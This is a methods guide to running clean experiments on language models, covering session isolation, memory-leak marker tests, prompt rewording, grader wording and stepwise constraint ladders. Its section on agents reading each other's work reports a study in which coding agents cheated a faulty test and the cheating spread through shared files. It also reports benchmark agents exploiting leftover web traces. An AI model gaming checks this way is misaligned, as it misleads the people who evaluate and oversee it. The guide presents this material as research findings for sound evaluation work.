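Running a model on her own computer gives the experimenter the most control, but companies don't release the weights of models such as GPT-6 Astra, so she can't run those herself. An API request is usually the best way to test the model itself, for example whether it tends to add advice. To test what users of the ChatGPT app see, she has to use the app, even though she can't inspect everything. Gemini also works without an account, which keeps past chats and personalisation out of the trial, but a signed-out user can't choose the model.

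Two isolated requests with identical text can still get different answers, partly because of random sampling and partly because of the provider's server load, so a difference between two trials is not in itself a sign of a leak.

### Testing for leaks with a marker

The experimenter can test whether a route carries information between sessions by planting a detail in one session and looking for it in another. For the caffeine test, she could plant an invented name for her coffee grinder.

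1. She makes a list of 1,000 invented names and has a computer draw one at random, say "Belvarrow".
2. In an ordinary chat, she mentions that she has named her coffee grinder Belvarrow and uses it every morning. A random string of digits would make a poorer marker, because a memory feature designed to keep useful details might discard it.
3. She waits for the memory to update. An older version of Claude's memory took up to 24 hours, and OpenAI warns that updates to ChatGPT's memory can take time.
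4. She opens new sessions by the route that she plans to use, for example temporary chats. In some she asks for a label for her grinder. In others she asks what the grinder's name is and tells the model to guess if it doesn't know. None of these questions contains the marker.
5. She asks the same questions on a second account with the same settings, where nobody has planted the name.
6. She returns to the first account and asks them again in ordinary chats with memory on, to find out whether the questions can bring out the marker at all.

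The random draw makes a positive result easy to interpret. If nothing has leaked, a single guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the marker, whatever names the model prefers. Over 40 sessions with one guess each, the chance of at least one match is about 4%. The second account guards against mistakes in the procedure, such as a question that accidentally reveals the name.

Suppose the marker appears in 18 of 40 ordinary chats, in none of 40 temporary chats and in none of 40 chats on the second account. The temporary mode then seems to block the channel that carried the name. But if the marker had appeared in none of the ordinary chats either, its absence from the temporary ones would not be evidence that the mode blocks anything. She should run the whole test on accounts she won't use for the experiment, because the test fills their histories with talk of coffee.

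Even a well-run test in which the marker never appears does not prove that the sessions are isolated. If the marker had a 7% chance of appearing in each session, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of not seeing it in 40 sessions. The information might also be available but unused, since ChatGPT searches for personal context only when that is likely to improve a response. Memory can also change how a model answers without supplying any recognisable fact. For example, a product might not retain the name of the grinder but still keep a note that the user dislikes long replies.

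An experimenter can detect this last kind of leak with a marker that affects the behaviour under study. For example, she could tell the model on one account that she never wants tips, leave this out on a matching account, and then ask the caffeine question in new sessions on both. If advice is rarer on the first account, the preference has probably carried over, even if no reply mentions it.

Asking the model what it remembers is a poor substitute for these comparisons. The model may guess, or it may deny having a memory because such denials are common in its training data. The question can also trigger a search of past chats that a question about caffeine would not. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may be incomplete and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the model refer to a fact less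 often but leaves the original source in place.

### Resetting an agent's files

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running programs and editing files. Files it writes to disk remain after its context window is emptied. If the agent in the previous trial left a half-finished solution or a file of notes in its working directory, the next agent can read it.

Running each trial in a fresh container prevents most carryover from earlier sessions. A container is an isolated workspace that software builds from a fixed template. The agent can change anything inside it. When the trial ends, the experimenter destroys the container along with those changes and builds a new one from the same template. This does not undo changes to folders that the container shares with the host computer, or to outside databases, code repositories and online accounts.

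Without containers, a researcher can restore the files from a saved copy. She needs to delete the old folder first, because copying over it would leave behind any new files the agent created. She also needs to look outside the folder, since some programs keep notes or settings in the user's home directory. To check the result, she can compute a hash of all the files, a short code calculated from their contents, before each trial. If it doesn't match the hash of the saved copy, something has changed.

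The marker test is more conclusive for files than for chats. In one trial, the experimenter has the agent write a random word everywhere it can save something. She then resets the environment and searches for the word with an ordinary program. Because she can inspect the files directly, the result doesn't depend on whether a model mentions what it found.

When the agent runs on a provider's computers, the experimenter has to rely on the provider's controls. For longer tasks, Gemini can use a remote computer, which saves notes and code, and a remote browser, which keeps the cookies that log the user in to websites. Google makes this data available in future chats. Deleting chat activity does not remove it, so the user has to delete it separately in the task settings.

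### Traces on the live web

A fresh container does not undo changes that an agent has made to the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported this problem in its runs of BrowseComp, a test in which agents must find obscure information online. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page, so when agents typed parts of the test questions into the search boxes, they created pages that agents in later runs could find. One agent correctly worked out that other AI agents had been searching for the same puzzle.

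The wording of a query can reveal how an earlier agent broke down the question or what answer it suspected, even if the pages didn't contain answers. Agents given the same question also tend to run similar searches, which makes them more likely to find one another's traces. Each run can add more pages, so repeating the test changes its conditions.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports a related problem, in which search agents retrieved test questions together with their answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. That leak came from people who had published the test, but the leak on the shopping sites came from the trials themselves, so it is a form of carryover.

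Blocking individual web addresses did not solve the problem for Anthropic, because new pages can appear on any site that works this way. For the caffeine test, the experimenter can turn off web search. If a test needs the web, she can give every agent the same saved copy of a set of pages, or a search tool that doesn't send queries to public sites. If neither is practical, she can search for the wording of her questions before and after the experiment and keep a list of every address the agents visited.

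Rerunning the affected trials shows how much a leak changed the result, if at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a correction to the model's BrowseComp results. In the multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic found 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. It removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

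### Agents that read each other's work

Trials that run at the same time can also affect one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect test, so correct code always failed. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

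Each agent had its own copy of the task. In the team conditions, it could also open a shared file of its teammates' code from the previous round, usually with a label showing whether the automated check had accepted the code. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

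Team agents differed from single agents in their instructions as well as in their contact with other agents. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. In a later experiment, Vaid kept the instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

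When the shared file presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated. An experimenter who forgets to clear old files from a working directory could accidentally create much the same situation.

A fresh session removed most of the carryover to a new problem. Among agents that continued in the same conversation with an empty shared file, 70% cheated on the second problem if they had seen a cheat accepted during the first, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

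In the largest experiment, Vaid arranged agents in 12 networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Agents that influence one another in this way are not independent trials. If 100 agents share a folder and one starts a habit that the rest copy, the experimenter has 100 results but may have observed only one chance event. The largest experiment involved more than 9,000 agents but provides only 12 independent observations of how a whole network behaves. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to one another. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such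 a difference.

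## How to separate a behaviour from the wording of the prompt

Suppose an experimenter asks a model "How much caffeine does a cup of filter coffee contain?" in 1,000 clean sessions, and the model adds advice in 300 of them. She can be fairly sure that it adds advice between 27% and 33% of the time when the question is worded this way. She doesn't know the rate for the request in general, because she has tested only one wording. Another 1,000 sessions with the same wording would only make the estimate for that wording more precise.

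*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. Each model judged every pair 20 times under an instruction beginning "You are an impartial judge" and 20 times under one containing the phrase "a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict differed between the two instructions on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these may have been close calls decided by chance. The second instruction also included steps to follow, so the two were not perfectly equivalent.

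### Four degrees of change

| Change | Example for the caffeine question | What a persisting behaviour rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The same words in lower case, after the label "Question:" | Capitals, punctuation and spacing |
| Synonym-level paraphrase | "How much caffeine is there in a cup of filter coffee?" | The particular words that changed |
| Independently written wording | "Drip brew: typical milligrams of caffeine per serving?" | One author's phrasing and sentence structure |
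| New scenario that poses the same test | "At what temperature does olive oil start to smoke?" | The topic of caffeine |

The last column applies only if the behaviour persists. If the behaviour disappears, something the experimenter changed made a difference, but the more she changed, the harder it is to tell which part of the change mattered.

A prompt's layout can change a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only layout features such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. It tested ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, on models that are now old. The gap between a model's accuracy in its best and worst layouts had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 in the most extreme case, with LLaMA-2-13B. In two comparisons between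 models, the one that led by at least two points in one layout trailed by at least two in another about 14% of the time.

A new scenario has to give the model a similar opportunity to show the behaviour. A model asked for the smoking point of olive oil could add a tip about frying, but it would have little advice to add about the height of Mount Everest. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) uses new scenarios to test whether models give up a position when a user pushes. In one scenario, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. The researchers developed their scoring rules on three scenarios, froze the rules, and then wrote six more scenarios, which they registered in advance as a replication. The results from those six therefore can't be due to rules tailored to them.

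### Writing the wordings

To get independent wordings, the experimenter first has to tell the authors what to ask without giving them a sentence to copy. She can use a list:

- Wanted: the amount of caffeine
- Drink: coffee made with a paper filter
- Portion: an ordinary cup
- Not mentioned: why the person is asking, anything about them, or what kind of reply they want

Wang, Bohus and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing the Acquisition of Natural Language Corpora*, compared three ways of conveying a request, such as one for a Chinese restaurant in Seattle. Writers saw a model sentence, a short scenario or a list, and put the request in their own words. Out of 9,360 responses, the researchers found 107 clear mistakes by writers who saw a sentence, 77 by those who saw a scenario and 59 by those who saw a list. Leaving out the model sentence therefore doesn't seem to make writers less accurate.

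The examples shown to writers also influence how they reword a prompt. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, asked online workers to reword sentences. When the examples in the instructions only swapped individual words, 90% of the workers' sentences kept the original meaning. When the examples also changed the sentence structure, only 74% did, but the sentences differed more from the originals. On a 0-to-100 scale that rises as a sentence shares fewer words and short phrases with the original, they scored 68 instead of 55.

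It helps to have several people write the prompts, because people differ in the words they use. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* reports surprisingly large variation in the words people spontaneously choose for the same object. The writers should work alone and shouldn't know what the experimenter expects to find. A writer who knew the test was about unwanted advice might write a question that invites advice.

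Many researchers have a language model reword an existing prompt instead of collecting independently written ones. This takes little effort, but every version derives from the same original, and the rewording model tends to favour certain phrasings. Most of the evidence on prompt wording comes from such paraphrases. The twelve pressure scripts of Dutta and colleagues are closer to independent wordings because two authors wrote them.

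### Measuring how much two wordings share

People writing independently can still produce nearly the same sentence. Wang and colleagues found that, for some requests, writers put the details in the same order whatever order the instructions used. The experimenter therefore needs to measure how much their wording overlaps.

Suppose she keeps her own question as wording A, and two colleagues who haven't seen it write wordings B and C from the list.

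- A: "How much caffeine does a cup of filter coffee contain?"
- B: "What amount of caffeine is in a cup of filter coffee?"
- C: "Drip brew: typical milligrams of caffeine per serving?"

She first removes function words such as "how", "much", "of" and "per". This leaves five content words in A (caffeine, cup, filter, coffee, contain), five in B (amount, caffeine, cup, filter, coffee) and six in C (drip, brew, typical, milligrams, caffeine, serving). The overlap of two wordings is the number of content words they share divided by the number of distinct content words across both.

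| Pair | Shared content words | All distinct content words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |

B's author never saw A, but the two are about as similar as a paraphrase and its original, partly because every content word in B comes from the experimenter's list. The experimenter could use a drawing instead of a list, but Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which drawings produced varied sentences that did not all mean exactly the same thing. For this test, she might replace B with a wording from another author. There is no standard threshold for overlap, so she should choose a maximum before she collects the wordings.

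She also has to state how she counted the shared words. Including function words lowers the overlap between A and B from 0.67 to 0.43, because the question has the same nouns in both but different wording around them.

Counting content words can miss the part of a prompt that matters most. In Himmelreich's trolley experiment, the trouble seemed to come from "Should I", which contains only function words. Two prompts could both begin with that phrase and share no content words. The experimenter should therefore also look for shared phrases, including their function words. A and B share the five-word phrase "a cup of filter coffee", while the longest phrase C shares with either is "of caffeine".

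### Checking that the meaning is the same

The less wording two prompts share, the harder it is to show that they ask the same thing. A and B plainly ask the same thing, but C might not. A serving might be larger than a cup, and some readers might take "drip brew" to mean cold-drip coffee, which can be stronger. Either reading could imply more caffeine, which is a better reason for a warning. If C produced more advice than A, the model might therefore be responding to a difference in meaning rather than in wording.

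The experimenter can ask raters to compare the wordings. The raters should not know who wrote the wordings, what result she expects or how any model has responded. She can ask them whether a complete answer to one wording would also be a complete answer to the other. For this test, she should also ask whether either wording gives more reason to offer advice. She can include a few pairs she knows are not equivalent, such as A and "What ought I to know about the caffeine in filter coffee?", to check that the raters notice the difference.

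Raters will disagree about whether some pairs of sentences are paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues rejected "Is EECS 378 easier than EECS 280?" as a paraphrase of "Which is easier out of EECS 378 and EECS 280?" because the first is answered with a yes or no and the second with the name of a course. Many of their workers had treated such questions as the same. Even the two researchers who rated the sentences agreed only moderately before discussing them, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

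Without a proper check, changing a prompt's wording can also change what the answers mean. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) replaces a withdrawn version that measured whether models give the same verdict when the instructions change. One instruction in that version reversed the meaning of the answers, so a model that gave the same verdict under that instruction and another appeared to contradict itself. In the new version, a program checks that both instructions ask for the same set of answers and that each answer means the same thing in both. Bellibatlu and colleagues also had language models compare the instructions, and the models all agreed that the meanings matched. But the models had consulted the program that generated the instructions and the tests those instructions were supposed to pass, so the researchers called this check circular and did not rely on it.

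Doubts about whether two prompts mean the same thing matter most when their results differ. If A and C produce advice equally often, a difference in meaning could hide an effect of wording only if the two effects happened to cancel out. But suppose advice appears in 30 of 100 replies to A and in 5 of 100 replies to C (invented numbers). C is clipped, like a search query, and the model may have answered in the same style and left out the advice. The experimenter can test this with a version that keeps C's content words but forms a full sentence, "How many milligrams of caffeine are in a typical serving of drip brew?" If advice returns to about 30 in 100, the clipped style is the likely cause. If not, she can change "serving" to "cup" and try again.

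She should fix the original set of wordings before testing any model. If she tried twenty wordings and kept the five that produced the most advice, even a model that rarely gives advice would appear to have a strong tendency to give it. She should report the later variations on C separately, as follow-up tests.

### Rewording questions that have a correct answer

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). GSM8K has school maths problems, MATH-Hard has harder ones, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. One language model reworded each problem, a second discarded any version whose correct answer had changed, and a third marked the eight models' answers. About 20 rewordings per problem remained. Some were more polite, some framed the problem around a farmer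 or an artist, and some broke it into smaller questions.

The reported score is the share of problems a model solved in the original wording. The worst score counts only problems it solved in every version, including the original, and the best score counts problems it solved in at least one version.

| Model and benchmark | Worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
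| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-Hard | 0.8% | 26.0% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

On average, the worst and best scores were 74.7 points apart. The worst score combines the least favourable wording of every problem, so an unlucky choice of a single wording would not necessarily have reduced Phi-4's score to 38%. The worst score also falls as researchers add more wordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions of a problem would solve all of them only 36% of the time. The best score rises as wordings are added. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random 20 times would have a more than 99% chance of being right at least once.

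The results for individual kinds of rewording are easier to interpret. Breaking a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding white space made 11.7% wrong. The kinds that caused the most errors were largely the same across models. Sclar and colleagues had found that a layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so these rewordings may have made the problems harder more consistently across models than layout changes do.

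Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. No human checked that the meanings matched, and the list of changes for longer problems includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity". In one example, which asks for the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 solved three rewordings but replied that it had insufficient information when the problem was broken into smaller questions. The part of that version printed in the paper gives no thicknesses. If the rest gives none either, Phi-4's reply was correct.

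The results also depended on which models did the rewording, checking and marking. In the main experiment, the tested models got an average of 46% of problems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one rewording. With different models doing those three jobs, the average fell to between 34% and 36%. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The scores may have fallen because the models had seen the original questions during training. Models may also have seen well-known tests of behaviour, such as the trolley problem, which is another reason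 to write new wordings.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

An experimenter with thousands of replies may use a language model to grade which ones contain advice. The grader's instructions are also a prompt, and their wording can change the count even if the replies stay the same.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models as graders, using five wordings of each instruction. One wording asked "Is the response understandable?" and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". With 12 datasets and several types of grading task, this made 825 combinations. The wordings of an instruction had an average word overlap of 0.38. Human raters scored them 76 out of 100 for whether they set the same task, which is high but leaves some room for differences in meaning.

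When the researchers ran identical instructions five times, the grader's verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the reworded instructions, they reported an overall kappa of 0.24, although the averages in their main table come to 0.40. Ten people who graded with the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. The wording could also change which model ranked first. When the graders marked factual answers from four models, a model's rank changed in 43% of comparisons between instructions. On one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed.

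Subasic and colleagues also tested whether instructions with more similar meanings, as measured by a language model, produced more similar verdicts. They found almost no relationship and concluded that graders respond to superficial features of the text. But nearly all the instructions had similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.95, and such a narrow range makes a relationship hard to detect.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used an easily copied design in which each of 25 graders judged an item four times, twice with each of two instructions. Repeating an instruction showed how often a grader disagreed with itself even when the wording stayed the same, and the researchers subtracted this from the disagreement between the two instructions. Changing the wording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, by about 6 points when they judged whether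 a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose the better of two texts. After the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the first two results clearly exceeded the 2-point minimum they had set.

Whether a reply contains advice is a yes-or-no judgement, so the 6-point figure is probably a better guide for the caffeine test than the 18-point one. The experimenter can write the grading question in several ways, apply each version twice to the same saved replies and read the replies on which the versions disagree. Those replies may well be borderline, such as one that says most people limit themselves to four cups a day.

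Combining several wordings can help. On one dataset, Subasic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between human scores and the average score from the five versions. The correlation rose to 0.63 when they used only verdicts on which more than half of the versions agreed. Part of that gain probably comes from leaving out the difficult cases.

### When new words add a new message

Some apparent rewordings change what the user is asking for. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested sycophancy in nine open models with eight versions of each prompt. One version was neutral. Others added a sentence in which the user sounded certain, asked for reassurance, expressed distress or mentioned that other people agreed. The last version told the model to make an independent judgement. The situation was the same in every version, but a user who asks for reassurance is making a different request from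 one who doesn't.

To measure how often a model's behaviour changed between versions of the same item, Huang and colleagues labelled each response as sycophantic or not and calculated the share of version pairs with different labels. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If one version differs from the other seven, the score is 7/28, or 0.25. The highest possible score is 16/28, or 0.57, when the versions split evenly. On statements that contained an unsupported assumption, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.23. Its sycophancy rate with the neutral prompt was 50%, which does not indicate how much the added sentences would affect it.

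The score can't show whether the model reacted to the request for reassurance or to its wording. To find out, Huang and colleagues reworded three of the added sentences in two other ways and tested the new versions on some of the items. The table shows how many percentage points each added sentence changed the sycophancy rate by, compared with the neutral prompt. The second set of items consists of posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

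| Added sentence | Statements, original wording | Statements, average of two new wordings | Posts, original wording | Posts, average of two new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asks for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Five of the six effects kept their direction, and the exception was close to zero in both cases. The effect of asking for reassurance therefore seems to come from the request rather than from one way of phrasing it, although an average of two wordings could hide a difference between them. Likewise, if "I've been sleeping badly" increases the amount of advice, the experimenter should check whether "I was up half the night again" does too.

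### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model can give the same answer in different forms, and a rigid scoring method may accept only some of them. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier research. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. They scored the responses with the usual automatic methods and with a language model that compared each response with the correct answer.

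The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible options, without using its written reply. These probabilities can shift when the instructions label the options with numbers instead of letters. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions, scored this way, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model marked the written replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. Scores on a set of maths problems varied little with the instructions under either method, but there the automatic method already recognised equivalent forms of an answer.

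This probably explains part of the 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues reported, because they also scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. It can't explain the results of Thakur and colleagues in the same way, because they scored answers with a language model that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one mainly compares average scores and the other counts changes on individual problems. An average can stay almost constant while some answers become right and others become wrong. Hua and colleagues also had people mark some of the responses. For 73% of questions, all 12 versions of the instructions led to the same mark, and for the other 27%, at least one version changed whether the model was right.

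Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that using a language model as the scorer raises the question of how sensitive the scorer is. That sensitivity may not have mattered much here, because the scorer was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it, which is easier than rating the quality of a text. Two different scorers also gave almost identical results on the science questions.

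Scoring can cause the same problem in tests of behaviour that, unlike the six benchmarks, have no correct answers. Suppose the experimenter counts a reply as advice only if it contains "you should" or "avoid". Wording A might lead the model to write "You should avoid coffee in the evening", while the clipped wording C leads it to write "Best before 2 p.m." Both replies contain advice, but she would count only the first and wrongly conclude that the wording had changed the behaviour.

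Better scoring may remove less of the variation in such tests, however. For example, a more flexible scorer would not have counted the refusals in Himmelreich's trolley experiment as a yes. A maths problem has the same correct answer however it is worded, but no such standard determines whether a reply about caffeine should end with a tip, so small differences in wording may have more influence on the reply.

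## How to add constraints one step at a time

An experimenter who finds advice in the replies to several wordings of the caffeine question may next want to know how much instruction it takes to stop the advice. Testing one instruction would show only whether that instruction works. She can learn more from a constraint ladder, which is a series of prompts, fixed in advance, where each prompt, or rung, adds one constraint to the previous prompt. She measures how often the advice appears at each rung to see where it stops or takes another form. A ladder can also show where a behaviour starts, such as the rung at which a model begins to refuse.

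### Five rungs for the caffeine test

| Rung | Sentence added | What the sentence contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "How much caffeine does a cup of filter coffee contain?" | The request itself |
| 1 | "Give facts only." | A general limit on content |
| 2 | "Do not make any recommendations." | The name of the unwanted behaviour |
| 3 | "Do not add closing remarks." | A ban on the place where a tip would naturally go |
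| 4 | "I will discard any answer that contains advice." | A consequence |

The prompt at rung 3 is the question followed by the next three sentences. Each trial sends one rung's full text in a clean session, so a model answering rung 3 has not already answered rung 2.

The experimenter writes all five prompts before collecting any replies. Otherwise, she could tailor each prompt to the tips in the previous replies, or stop adding constraints after a run in which the advice was absent by chance.

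She also needs to decide in advance how to classify the replies. At rung 2, a model might replace "Avoid coffee in the evening" with "Caffeine taken in the evening can disturb sleep." The second sentence contains no recommendation, so the advice count would fall even though the reader gets much the same message. She can record warnings phrased as facts in one category and refusals in another, since refusals contain no advice but also don't answer the question.

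### Why each rung needs its own session

Most people tighten their instructions inside a single chat, so rung 3 always arrives in the fourth message, after three replies that may already contain tips. If the advice then stops, the cause could be the new sentence, the number of turns or something in the earlier replies. People also tend to add a constraint only when the last reply disappointed them, so the chats that reach rung 3 are mostly ones in which the model has failed three times. These chats provide little evidence of how rung 3 works in general.

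Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when a request arrives in pieces. They split 600 tasks into short messages. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour and how many melt. Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times under each condition. When the pieces came one per turn, the models scored on average 39% lower than on the original tasks.

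The pieces were worded differently from the original, which could have caused the drop. To test this, Laban and Hayashi also sent all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains only a small part of the drop.

In another condition, the user repeated everything said so far at every turn and added one piece, so the last message contained the whole task. This is closer to adding constraints one step at a time. GPT-4o scored 65.3%, compared with 90.9% for the bulleted list, and GPT-4o-mini scored 61.8%, compared with 84.4%. Pasting the full text of each step into the same chat therefore doesn't make the steps equivalent to clean sessions.

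The loss may be smaller for the caffeine ladder because every rung is a complete request. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at details missing from the early turns and then relied on those guesses. Li and colleagues still found gaps of 14 to 22 points between the two ways of delivering a task, with the smallest for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the loss is not inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents, reports that at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, and the training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed at least three quarters of the gap.

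Some tests of instruction following increase the number of requirements and the number of turns together, so their effects can't be separated. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews one called Multi-IF, which adds a requirement at each of three turns. The compliance of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, but either the added requirements or the added turns could have caused the drop. More turns alone can reduce compliance. In another test that Kutomanov describes, models' accuracy in following a single unchanging constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 turns.

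A single chat also makes it hard to tell whether the advice returns to its earlier rate when the experimenter withdraws the last constraint. In Shnaidman's tests, how much of the earlier pressure's effect survived a request to start over varied widely. On a set of difficult exam-style questions, the smallest Qwen model gave the user's wrong answer an average probability of 9% in a clean conversation and still 73% after the request to start over. For a larger Qwen model, tested on common misconceptions, the figures were 10% and 11%.

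Shnaidman's users pushed false answers instead of adding constraints, so these figures can't be used to predict what would happen with the caffeine question. They do show that an experimenter can't assume a model returns to its starting point. If she uses separate sessions, she doesn't need that assumption, because she can rerun rung 1 at any time.

### When a single chat is the right design

An experimenter who wants to know what happens when real users tighten their instructions should keep the earlier replies in the session, because they are part of what she is studying. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports that four rounds of feedback on programming tasks raised the average share of constraints satisfied from 63.0% to 83.4%. Testing each step in a separate session would not have shown this improvement.

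She still needs a comparison that accounts for the number of turns. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals under five to eight firm constraints. In one condition, the user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty or an extra component. In another, with the same number of turns, the user only wrote "Continue." The proposals followed the constraints less well after the requests for improvement, scoring 0.33 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4 than after the neutral turns. Adjusting for the length of the final proposal left the difference almost unchanged.

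The caffeine test could use three conditions that all end with the complete text of rung 4:

- a clean session that contains nothing else
- a chat in which the user has already sent rungs 0 to 3, one per turn
- a chat in which the user has already asked the plain question four times

If the two chats differ, the likely cause is the gradual tightening, including its effect on the model's earlier replies. A difference between the repeated question and the clean session would show the effect of an earlier conversation without any tightening. Gradual delivery can matter in itself, as Dutta and colleagues found when they spread a user's pressure over several turns.

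### How compliance falls as constraints accumulate

Each added constraint gives a model another chance to fail. If a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it satisfies all *k* constraints is 0.95 to the power *k*, which is about 74% for six constraints and 60% for ten.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 models using an early test that adds one constraint at each level. A typical series starts with a request for five films, then asks for Chinese films, then for Chinese films released before 1990. Each level was a separate one-message prompt. GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 84.7% of cases at level 1, and in 75.6%, 70.8%, 73.9% and 61.9% at levels 2 to 5.

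The rise from level 3 to level 4 shows why an experimenter has to run every level, even if the behaviour seems to have disappeared partway through. By FollowBench's measure of consistency, a failure by GPT-4 at one level carried over to the higher levels only 42% of the time.

A version of GPT-4 also graded many of the FollowBench answers, which may have made the decline look less steep than it was. Kutomanov cites a later experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a grading model passed 65.7% of the answers, while an ordinary program that checked each instruction passed 21.3%.

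In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models for short texts that met one to twelve constraints at once, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. She graded the texts using only programs. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

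Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following ends at five or six simultaneous constraints, but this is true only of the two best models and counts success at least half the time as reliable. The success rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at three or fewer for the other 12 models. The limit also depends on the settings. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its maximum output length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

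She found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07, which supports the multiplication rule. But multiplying eight rates of 41% gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% she observed, probably because 41% is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard constraints. A strong model often satisfies all eight constraints when they are easy. The rule requires one model's rates on the actual constraints in the prompt.

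It also assumes that those rates stay the same as the prompt grows, and in Vasileva's data they didn't. The average rate for a single constraint alone was about 72%, and each further constraint reduced that rate by about 8% of its value. So the 74% and 60% in the example above are probably too high.

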